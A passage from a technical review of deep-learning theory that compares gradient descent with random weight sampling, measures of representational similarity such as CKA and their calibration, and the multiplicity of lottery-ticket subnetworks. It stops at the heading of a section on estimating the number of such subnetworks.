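|---|---|---|
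| Both negative | none | 1/4 |
| Both positive | left lit, right lit, both lit | 1/4 |
| Left positive, right negative, left larger in size | left lit, both lit | 1/8 |
| Left positive, right negative, right larger in size | left lit | 1/8 |
| Right positive, left negative, right larger in size | right lit, both lit | 1/8 |
| Right positive, left negative, left larger in size | right lit | 1/8 |

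Two pixels, each on or off, allow 16 yes-or-no functions. A single threshold neuron without a bias can compute six of them, and two of those six each occupy twice as large a share of the possible weight settings as each of the other four. No weight setting makes the neuron compute "exactly one pixel lit".

Now suppose the training data contain only the left-lit and the fully lit picture, both with the answer 1. Two functions fit: "any pixel lit", with a share of 1/4, and "left pixel lit", with 1/8. Someone who draws random weights until the neuron fits the data will get the first function two times in three. In general,

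P(f | data) = P(f) ÷ (total share of all functions that fit the data)

for any f that fits. The data rule functions out, and the architecture sets the odds among those that remain.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the number of input patterns for which such a neuron with n inputs outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. (In the table, the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 each have a share of 1/4.) Only one function outputs 0 everywhere, while many output 1 on about half the patterns, so a lopsided function gets a larger share on average than a balanced one. With seven inputs, "always 0" has a share of 1/128, while the seven functions with a single 1 average 1/896 each. Adding layers strengthens this preference. When Mingard and colleagues sampled 100 million random settings, the functions'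 frequencies differed by many orders of magnitude, and the complex ones were rare.

### How often SGD and random sampling reach the same function

A preference in untrained networks matters only if it survives training. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by counting the functions that trained networks learned. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd from even digits on 10,000 MNIST images, and repeated this a million times from different random starts, stopping each run once the network made no training errors. They defined a function as the list of labels a network gave to 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions.

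The comparison required random networks that fit the same 10,000 images. Nobody could find these by drawing weights at random, so the researchers used an approximation. As networks become infinitely wide, their outputs at random initialisation approach a known probability distribution, a Gaussian process, which one can condition on the training labels and sample from directly.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results under both SGD and random sampling, and their probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the map from weights to functions is the main reason networks generalise, and that choices such as the optimiser and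 batch size have second-order effects.

The figure of 10³⁰ makes the agreement look a little more striking than it is. Both methods averaged fewer than two mistakes per hundred images, which limits them to a tiny fraction of the possible functions. The paper also found that mistakes on different images were nearly independent, so a close match between function probabilities mostly shows that the two methods tend to misclassify the same images. The comparison also uses an infinitely wide network in place of the real one. When the paper used the tangent kernel, the infinite-width model of gradient descent itself, the functions it found covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs.

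### Drawing weights until the data fit

Chiang and colleagues avoided the approximation by drawing actual weights, each uniformly between −1 and 1, until a network classified every training image correctly. They called this "guess and check". On very small training sets, its test accuracy was comparable to SGD's, as was the accuracy of Pattern Search, which changes weights step by step without computing gradients.

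Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. They produced 2,000 small convolutional networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guess and check's stayed the same.

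Multiplying all the weights in a layer by a constant makes these networks' outputs larger or smaller without changing which class wins, so the scale doesn't affect guess and check, but it does affect SGD. Large weights give large outputs, which bring the loss close to zero once every training image is classified correctly. The gradients then shrink, and training stalls at a solution that only just separates the classes. The original comparison had in effect cut SGD short. This made a difference of almost 13 points, which came from the initialisation recipe rather than the particular weights drawn.

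Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted all the training images, but SGD almost always improved their performance on new images. So in this setting, SGD reaches unusually good solutions that take up little of the space of networks that fit the training images.

They then varied the size of the networks, with at most 32 training images:

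- Wider networks did better when SGD trained them. Guess and check gained almost nothing from width, and its chance of fitting the data stayed the same. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD.
- Deeper networks did worse under guess and check, and no better or worse under SGD. Since both methods followed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attributed this effect to the architecture. They expect depth to help when there are more data.

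### Why a typical fitting network can generalise

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proved that guess and check generalises, on the main condition that some much narrower "teacher" network gives the correct labels. Its main theorem assumes that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero.

Let p be the probability that a random draw computes the same function as the teacher. Guess and check will hit such a draw after about 1/p tries, if nothing else fits first, so it is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p candidates. A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of all inputs fits N random examples with probability below (1 − ε)^N. For it to be unlikely that any bad candidate on the list survives, N has to be about log(1/p) / ε. The exact condition, for a chance of failure of at most δ, is

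N ≥ [log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)] / ε

The argument also requires that p, the probability that randomly drawn weights copy the teacher, is not too small. A network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output has 101,000 weights. It copies a teacher with five hidden neurons if five of its own hidden neurons have the right incoming weights (500 in all) and all 1,000 outgoing weights are right, which means zero for the 995 spare neurons. The spare neurons' 99,500 incoming weights can be anything. With four possible values per weight, p is at least 4^−1,500, and about 21,000 examples are enough for 90% accuracy. A standard bound that counts every weight would require 1.4 million.

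Simple functions are common in weight space because they leave most of the weights unused. Buzaglo and colleagues compare this to fixed-length descriptions in which everything after the word "END" is ignored. A short description can be completed in a huge number of ways, so a random string is far more likely to encode a given short description than a given long one.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the theorem to deep networks with continuous weights. An exact copy of the teacher then has probability zero, so the proof has to allow each weight a small margin of error. The paper also covers training sets with some wrong labels, which the network must fit too. The guarantee for such sets is weak for wide networks because the bound on the error grows with the share of wrong labels times the width.

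It is unknown how narrow a teacher can be for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that, for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the bound would match an error of 25% if there were a teacher with a twentieth of the channels, or about 159,000 weights. The theorem also doesn't cover SGD. It shows that bad solutions are a vanishing share of those that fit the training data, so a training method could generalise badly only by favouring them. Peleg and Hein's results suggest that SGD favours a small share of the solutions that fit, and that the solutions in this share generalise well.

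### What changes with more data

Peleg and Hein's result was negative, but a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, using simulation methods from molecular physics, found that typical networks that fit the training data often performed as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD, or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noted that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 images and Yang and colleagues far more, and tested dataset sizes in between.

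The networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. A random walk flipped a few weights at a time, and the more often it had visited a combination of training and test accuracy, the less likely it became to accept that combination again. The corrections needed to even out the visits give an estimate of how many weight settings have each combination. One estimate took 645 hours. The table gives test accuracy for the basic network, with the most common value among networks that fit the training data under "random".

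| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap shrinks from about 30 points to 13.5 on the digits and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

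Some of that shrinkage is bound to happen as both methods get closer to 100% accuracy. In relative numbers of mistakes, the two methods converged on clothing, but gradient descent's advantage grew on the digits. On the digits, random networks made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The ratios moved in the same directions for the deeper and wider networks.

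*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) offers a reason why the amount of data should matter. The better solution that a network would learn from a large dataset also fits a small part of that dataset. The paper suggests that training on the small part never finds this solution because worse solutions that also fit it take up more of the parameter space. Adding data rules out those worse solutions.

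### Explaining a solution and finding one

Gradient descent may be unnecessary for explaining why solutions generalise, yet indispensable for finding them. The experiments and theorems above bear on the first claim, and there is little doubt about the second. A classifier that guessed at random would label 16 two-class images correctly once in 65,536 tries, and 32 images once in about 4.3 billion. The number of random networks that must be tried grows similarly fast, which is why Peleg and Hein went no further. Madhow and Wang say that the learner they analyse is infeasible to run.

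Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how likely random initialisation is to land near the trained weights of Pythia 31M, a small language model. They moved away from those weights in many directions and measured how far they could go before the model's predictions changed noticeably. They estimated the probability of drawing initial weights from that neighbourhood at about one in 10 to the power 360 million. The method tends to underestimate this probability, and the figure leaves out equivalent networks with reordered neurons, though counting those would barely change it.

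Scherlis and Belrose nevertheless favour a version of the volume hypothesis, though they think the strongest version is "likely false". In the strongest version, the probability that training reaches a given weight setting depends only on that setting's error and its probability at initialisation. In their preferred version, this holds only when comparing whole low-error regions. On this view, the optimiser lowers the error, and the architecture makes simple functions abundant among the places where training can end up. In support, they trained an image network to fit its training data but do badly on certain other images, and found that it occupied a smaller volume than a normally trained one. This shows a link between volume and generalisation, but not that a region's volume determines how likely gradient descent is to end there. They suggest a more direct test that measures what share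 of *starting* weights leads to each trained behaviour.

Random search can succeed in large models once gradient descent has trained them. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tried 5,000 random changes to the weights of a trained 7-billion-parameter language model and combined the best. On a number puzzle, this did about as well as standard reinforcement learning. The method did not work on small models because useful changes were too rare near their trained weights. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar search that improved 12 of 18 models on school mathematics problems. The search succeeded more often when a wide region of weights produced the desired behaviour.

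### Functions are not features

These comparisons only cover what networks output. Mingard and colleagues would count networks A and B from the two-pixel example as the same function, even though one compares the pixels and the other counts them. So even if SGD and random sampling agreed perfectly on outputs, they could still produce different features.

Volume might still have some influence on features. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed deep networks without nonlinear operations and found that robustness to noise in the weights forces a network to use task-specific representations, while good generalisation and robustness to noisy inputs do not. A solution that still works when its weights change also fills more of weight space, so if this result carries over to ordinary networks, the largest regions would favour particular features as well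 as particular functions.

*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) found clear internal differences between two kinds of network that had learned modular arithmetic. Some were sampled from among the typical solutions, and others were trained with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent. Both kinds generalised, but the sampled networks' weight matrices made substantial use of more independent directions. When both then had to memorise new, noisy examples, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained networks kept about 75%.

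## The view that the data decide which features appear

With more training data, fewer functions fit, so the architecture's bias towards some functions can matter less. Two of the functions that the single threshold neuron can compute fit both the left-lit and the fully lit picture. If the training data also include the right-lit picture, with the answer 1, only "any pixel lit" fits, regardless of the starting weights or search method.

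On the data view, this argument about functions also applies to features. Suppose the hidden layer in the two-pixel task also had to support a second output, which should be 1 only when both pixels are lit. Network A, which compares the pixels, can't produce this output, because both its neurons are at zero whether the pixels are both dark or both lit. Network B, which counts the lit pixels, can, because its second neuron responds only when both are lit. Every further task rules out more sets of features, so networks trained on rich enough data should end up with similar features whatever their initialisation.

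### From matched neurons to the Platonic hypothesis

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image networks on ImageNet from different random weights, reaching accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations correlated best with its own. Some neurons had near-perfect matches, but the share whose best match had a correlation of 0.5 or less rose from 17% in the first layer to 92% in the fourth.

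When a neuron has no counterpart in another network, that network may still have the same feature, since one network might use six neurons to represent faces and the other five. Li and colleagues tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons. In the early layers this worked with only a few neurons, on average 4.7 in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. The predictions were poor in the deeper layers, for reasons they could not explain. They concluded that small groups of neurons cover the same low-dimensional space in different networks, but that the individual neurons divide this space differently.

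In 2020, Olah and colleagues turned the idea into a general hypothesis called universality, one of three claims they labelled speculative. They proposed that similar features form across models and tasks, as do similar circuits (the weighted connections between features). The standard example is the edge detector, which appears in the first layers of many image networks and in animal vision.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that networks with different architectures and training objectives, and even those trained on different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on one shared statistical model of the world. The name alludes to Plato's cave, with the training data as the shadows on the wall. They gave three reasons to expect this convergence.

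- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, as in the two-pixel example.
- If a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to be able to express it.
- Deep networks prefer simple fits, and larger ones may do so more strongly, which would keep them from using their spare capacity on idiosyncratic solutions.

Only the first of these is about the data. The third relies on the kind of bias that, under the volume hypothesis, comes from the architecture.

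Huh and colleagues also worked out an idealised case in which the data determine the answer exactly. The network assigns each item x a vector f(x) and learns to tell pairs of items that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough capacity and data, and under some conditions on the world, the best solution satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If two colours appear together four times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.4. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the network. If every event in the world also has exactly one image and one description, the probabilities are the same for images and text, so an image model and a text model arrive at the same table of similarities.

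Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues found that longer, more detailed captions made the representations of language and vision models more similar. Even in the ideal case, rotating all the vectors together leaves every product f(a) · f(b) unchanged, so the data determine which items are similar but not which neuron responds to what.

### Comparing layers whose neurons are in different orders

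Two layers may have different numbers of neurons, or have them in different orders, so researchers compare how the layers represent the same set of inputs. For each layer, they compute how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, then compare the two tables of similarities. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect these tables.

The most common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. Let X hold the activations of one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y hold those of the other layer. After subtracting each column's average,

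CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Networks A and B compute the same function on the four pictures, but the CKA between them is about 0.04. Over these pictures, the entries of XᵀX for network A are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.75, which gives ‖XᵀX‖ = 1.12. For network B the entries are 2, 1, 1 and 0.75, which gives 2.56. The entries of YᵀX are 0, 0, −0.25 and −0.25, and their squares add up to 0.125, so CKA is 0.125 / (1.12 × 2.56). Network A gives the dark and the fully lit picture identical activations, while B gives the two half-lit pictures identical activations. Comparing A with a copy of itself whose neurons have swapped places gives a CKA of exactly 1.

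Kornblith and colleagues report that CKA reliably finds the corresponding layers in networks trained from different initialisations. An older family of measures does not, because it gives the same result after any invertible linear change to a layer. When a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, such changes can turn almost any arrangement of the inputs into any other, so the older measures rate all layers as alike.

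Huh and colleagues preferred nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, one lists the k other inputs with the closest activations in each of the two layers and finds the share that appears on both lists. The score is the average of these shares over all inputs. With k = 1, networks A and B score 0, because the dark picture's nearest neighbour is the fully lit one in A and a half-lit one in B, and the other three pictures' nearest neighbours also differ between the networks.

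The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose that two layers with one neuron each give these activations to six words:

| | cat | dog | car | bus | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both layers, so the overlap is 1. CKA is only 0.25, because the vehicles are further from the animals than the fruit are in one layer, and the fruit are further in the other. CKA depends on all the distances, while nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which items are close.

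### How much similarity arises by chance

Huh and colleagues used nearest neighbours to compare 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models images and the language models the captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the agreement score reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

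Neither measure is zero for unrelated layers. With k = 10 and 1,024 items, two random lists of neighbours overlap by 10/1,023 on average, or about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance. With only two test inputs, CKA is always 1 if each layer's activations differ between them. For two layers of d neurons with independent random activations on n inputs, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for 256 neurons and 0.8 for 4,096. Larger models have wider layers, so their CKA can rise with size even if the layers have nothing in common.

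Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified this problem and a second one caused by model depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 4 layers each allow 16 comparisons, while two with 32 layers each allow 1,024, so the best score that arises by chance is usually higher for the deeper pair.

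Their remedy is to measure chance directly. They keep one model's activations as they are and shuffle the other's, so that an image's activations are now paired with those of some other image's caption. Repeating this a few hundred times shows what scores unrelated items produce. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

max( (score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and any score below the threshold becomes 0. The correction for depth applies each shuffle to all the layers at once and takes the best match again, so the threshold τ is based on the best of many chance scores. In tests on pure noise, raw CKA rose with width and depth while the calibrated score stayed at zero.

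They then repeated the comparison of language and vision models with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images, and correlated each measure's score with the capability of the language model. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, another measure that uses all the distances. It stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap. Calibrated CKA also showed no systematic rise with model size. A version of CKA that counts only very short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are. Comparisons of video and language models gave the same pattern, but only when the video models were large.

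Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They see this as a refinement, since networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. It also weakens the original evidence less than the name suggests. Huh and colleagues used nearest neighbours partly because they had found only a very weak trend with CKA, and the nearest-neighbour trend held up.

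### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

CKA differs from nearest-neighbour overlap in two ways. It covers all pairs of items instead of only close ones, and it compares amounts of similarity instead of the identity of neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences with a measure that covers the whole set of items but ignores distances. The measure uses each layer's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The score is the share of links that two layers' trees have in common.

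For the six words above, the tree in layer 1 links cat–dog, dog–car, car–bus, bus–apple and apple–pear. The tree in layer 2 links cat–dog, dog–apple, apple–pear, pear–car and car–bus. The trees share three of their five links, so the score is 0.6.

You and colleagues applied this measure to 204 language–vision pairs, with the same calibration. All the pairs agreed more than would be expected by chance, and agreement generally rose with model size, as it did with the nearest-neighbour measure. The two measures ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

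This conclusion needs some caution, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour (if no distances are tied). One link can do this for at most two items, so at least half the tree consists of nearest-neighbour links. In the example, all three shared links are nearest-neighbour links, and the two links that connect the pairs differ. The tree is therefore partly a local measure, and the high correlation doesn't by itself show that the long-range links agree.

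You and colleagues also tested what happens when the lengths of shared links have to match. After putting both layers on a common scale, they weighted each shared link by exp(−|log(length in one layer / length in the other)| / τ), where a smaller tolerance τ makes the test stricter.

| Tolerance τ | Weight of a link 10% longer in one layer | Nearest-neighbour score remaining | Spanning-tree score remaining |
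|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores fell, as they would under any stricter test, but their rise with model size also flattened for both measures, which is more informative. Capable models increasingly agree on which things belong together, but agree much less on how far apart those things are. You and colleagues point out that the spanning tree captures only one form of global structure, so others may behave differently.

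### Untrained networks as a control

Shuffling shows whether two layers agree more than they would on unrelated items, but not whether they *learned* to agree. Two pictures that are nearly identical pixel by pixel will produce similar activations in almost any network, trained or not. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues more generally that a representation depends on both the trained model and the inputs researchers give it, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement.

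This effect can be very strong in wide networks. In an untrained layer, the similarity of two inputs is a sum over many random neurons, so with enough neurons it is almost the same for every draw of the weights, as is the tangent kernel. Two untrained networks with different seeds can therefore have a CKA close to 1, even though no neuron in one corresponds to any neuron in the other.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, ran this control on 14 language models from eight families, using 800 reasoning problems. The untrained versions were more alike than the trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. These are raw scores, which chance inflates when layers are wide and there are only 800 problems. But the overlap among five nearest neighbours, which would be below 0.01 by chance, was also higher for the untrained versions, at 0.592 against 0.435. Usama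 and Chang conclude that training drives models apart from a similar starting point, and that much of the similarity between trained models comes from their shared architecture.

That is one possible reading. Untrained networks can agree because two problems share words, while trained networks can agree because the problems have related meanings. Training could replace most of the agreement based on words with a smaller amount based on meaning, so the total would fall even though the data had imposed something new. The score for trained models also depends heavily on the layer. It averaged 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could tell whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that.

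The argument that a demanding task leaves few good solutions implies that models should be most alike on the problems they solve. Usama and Chang found the opposite on three of their four sets of problems, though on one of these the difference was negligible. Overall, CKA was 0.897 on problems that most models failed and 0.830 on those that most solved. Only school mathematics fitted the prediction, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. To explain this after the fact, Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods while common-sense questions allow many.

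Comparing images with captions partly guards against the problem of shared inputs, because a picture and a sentence have no pixels or words in common. The agreement is lower, but it is better evidence of learning. Even untrained networks could still pick up some correlations, since pictures of the sea tend to be blue and their captions tend to contain the word "sea".

Similarity between different architectures is also better evidence for the data view than similarity between two seeds of one architecture, because nothing particular to one design can explain it. It could still come from what the designs share, and most current language models share the transformer design. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) studied smaller recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and found that similarity scores grouped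 them by architecture on each of three tasks.

The most direct test is to change the data. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one image network to the last layers of another through a learned linear connection. The combined network worked well even when one of the original networks had been trained on ImageNet and the other on pictures of places. The early layers were the easiest to exchange. If the data determine the early features, it must be through properties that most photographs share. Usama and Chang cite 2025 work that identified overlap in datasets and tasks as a cause of similarity between models.

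### Four runs of a small language model

Most of these studies compare finished models. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, instead followed a small transformer through training. It had 3 million weights, two layers and 16 attention heads. They trained it four times, changing both the initial weights and the order of the data.

For each head and each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, they measured how small random changes to the head's weights affected the prediction of that token, compared with predictions in general. The result, which they call a susceptibility, is negative if the head helps to predict the token and positive if it hinders the prediction. This gave each token 16 numbers, one per head. They then used a standard method for drawing maps of high-dimensional data to place tokens with similar numbers close together.

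Early in training, different kinds of token were mixed on the map. By the end they formed separate regions, with word beginnings in one, word endings in another, and numbers and spaces in their own. Tokens that complete a repeated pair, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat", moved away from the rest between steps 9,000 and 17,500 of 50,000. During that period the model developed attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it.

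All four runs produced similar maps, and the average susceptibilities for each kind of token followed similar curves during training, although different heads performed the corresponding functions. The clearest difference was that a cluster of tokens for strings of consecutive spaces broke away from the rest of the map partway through training in only two runs, but all four maps ended with a similar projecting region.

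The broad course of development was the same in four runs with different random starts and data orders, so neither determined it, though which heads performed which functions varied between runs. Every run used the same architecture and the same collection of text, so the study can't separate those two influences, and Wang and colleagues credit both. The similarity may also be easier to produce than it looks. In the run they studied most closely, a single axis accounted for 95% of the variation between tokens, and that axis mainly reflects whether the heads as a whole help or hinder a prediction.

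### From similar layers to similar features

A perfect similarity score between two layers doesn't determine their individual features. Suppose one layer, which doesn't set negative values to zero, has two neurons with activations h₁ and h₂, and a second layer has neurons with activations (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The distances between inputs are the same in both layers, so CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap are both 1. But if the first layer's neurons respond to "left lit" and "right lit", each neuron in the second responds to a combination of both. If features are directions instead of neurons, the two layers contain the same features, but the score doesn't identify which directions the network uses.

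CKA can also miss differences between layers, because it gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Suppose two layers share one feature with a variance of 100, and each has ten other features with a variance of 1, unrelated to anything in the other layer. With many test inputs, CKA is 100² / (100² + 10), or about 0.999, although ten of the eleven features in each layer have no counterpart in the other.

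Networks may also share information that they do not use. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly more often than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Removing the corresponding directions from a model changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of its answers, depending on the test.

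Landau and Keren (2026) raise a related philosophical objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. An internal state that correlates with dogs also correlates with dog-shaped patterns of light and with some horses in bad lighting, and similarity scores can't show which of these the state represents. They argue that finding out requires knowing how the rest of the network uses the state. In their view, the evidence so far is compatible with a weaker claim than the Platonic one, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

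## How many winning tickets a network contains

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialised network contains at least one winning subnetwork, which leaves open how many it contains. If each network had only one winner or none, the initial weights would matter a great deal, because training could succeed only when they happened to include a winner. If a network instead contains huge numbers of winners, almost any initial weights will include one, and what matters is how training ends up with one winner rather than another.

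### Pruning the same random weights five times

In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) tested whether one set of initial weights always leads to the same ticket. They drew five sets of initial weights and ran iterative magnitude pruning five times on each, varying the random choice of training batches. They used a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a small ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

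Two unrelated masks that each keep t of a layer's N weights will share t²/N weights on average by chance, which is a fraction t/N of either mask. So if each mask keeps 10% of the weights, they share about 10% of what they keep. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives the spread around this average.

The table shows the overlap between masks from the same initial weights, for the middle layers.

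| Network and data | Expected by chance | Found | Found with less randomness in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 5–15% | 30–60% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0–12% | 5–45% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | 0–5% | 2.5–25% |

In the main runs, masks from the same initial weights overlapped about as much as unrelated masks would. If five masks each kept a random half of the weights, 3.1% of the weights would be expected to appear in none of them, and Grosse and Backes found 2–3%. No two tickets gave identical outputs, so they were not the same network with its neurons reordered. Grosse and Backes conclude that a random network contains a distribution of capable subnetworks.

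But not all of these masks are winners. The small networks were most accurate with 50% or 60% of their weights removed, and ResNet-18 with up to 90% removed. The masks in the table probably keep fewer weights than that. The paper gives conflicting pruning levels, but the chance overlaps imply that the masks keep about 10%, 5% and 2.5% of the weights. At 50% pruning, where accuracy was still highest, the overlap was again close to chance. However, a lightly pruned network has more weights than it needs, so it is not surprising that many different masks work.

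The runs with less randomness raise a more serious doubt about the chance-level overlaps. When Grosse and Backes held part of the randomness in training fixed, the overlap rose well above chance, as expected if the order of the data helps determine the ticket. However, the rank correlation between a network's initial and final weights also changed. For Fashion-MNIST, it was scattered around zero in the main runs and above 0.65 in the restricted ones. Fixing the batches should make separate runs more alike, but there is no reason it should keep a single run closer to its own starting weights. In the main runs, tickets from the same initial weights also had slightly *less* similar outputs than tickets from different ones. One possible explanation is that the main runs did not really start from the weights they were supposed to share. The chance-level overlaps need to be replicated before they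 can be treated as strong evidence.

### Many masks for one set of frozen weights

Strong tickets allow a cleaner test because their weights never change. In *Multi-Prize Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura (2021) proposed that a large enough random network contains several subnetworks that match a trained network without weight training. These subnetworks should still work when each surviving weight is replaced by its sign times a constant shared across the layer.

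Edge-popup trains a score for each weight, and their search method, biprop, adapts it to these two-valued weights. On CIFAR-10, biprop found a subnetwork with 20% of a random ResNet-18's weights that reached 94.66% accuracy, compared with 93.02% for the trained network. On ImageNet, a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 reached 72.67%, or 74.03% when the normalisation layers were also trained. As with edge-popup, these results are close to a trained ResNet-34's and below a trained Wide ResNet-50's.

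Diffenderfer and Kailkhura also proved that such subnetworks exist. For a target with l layers of n neurons, a random two-valued network with 2l layers contains a subnetwork within ε of the target, with probability at least 1 − δ, if its width is of order

l · n^(3/2) / ε + l · n · log(l · n / δ)

This guarantees only one subnetwork for a given target, but with two-valued weights, duplicates are easy to find. Ten weights of +1 and ten of −1 have 1,048,576 subsets, of which 184,756 add up to exactly zero. The subsets produce only 21 different sums, which helps explain why the width grows with 1/ε here and only with log(1/ε) when the weights can take any value.

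Gorbett and Whitley (2023), in *Randomly Initialized Subnetworks with Iterative Weight Recycling*, pointed out that the experimental evidence for multiple tickets in one network came mostly from varying how many weights to remove. They varied only the seed for the initial scores. Every search used the same 2.26 million random weights in a six-layer convolutional network and the same CIFAR-10 batches in the same order. They ran 15 searches per method with half the weights removed, and five at each higher level of removal.

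| Method | Weights removed | Average accuracy | Overlap between masks | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-popup | 50% | 89.6% | 51% | 50% |
| Edge-popup | 75% | 86.8% | 26% | 25% |
| Edge-popup | 90% | 79.7% | 10% | 10% |
| Biprop | 50% | 89.7% | 58% | 50% |
| Biprop | 75% | 88.6% | 36% | 25% |
| Biprop | 90% | 82.6% | 20% | 10% |

(The paper reports how often two masks agree about a weight, whether they both keep it or both remove it. The overlaps in the table follow from those figures.)

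Edge-popup's masks overlapped no more than random masks, yet their accuracies differed by only a few tenths of a point. One set of random weights therefore contains many different subnetworks that work about equally well on the same data. Biprop's masks overlapped more than random masks would, so some weights were more useful than others. Accuracy was seven to ten points lower at 90% pruning than at 50%, so the masks at 90% are good for their size but are not winning tickets.

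Subnetworks can have the same features even if their masks overlap little. Two subnetworks could have the same curve detector in different neurons, and comparing their masks weight by weight wouldn't reveal it.

A random network also holds winning tickets for more than one task. *Double-Scoring* (2026) describes how searches for different tasks can run in parallel on a single random network, each producing its own mask.

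### Estimating the number

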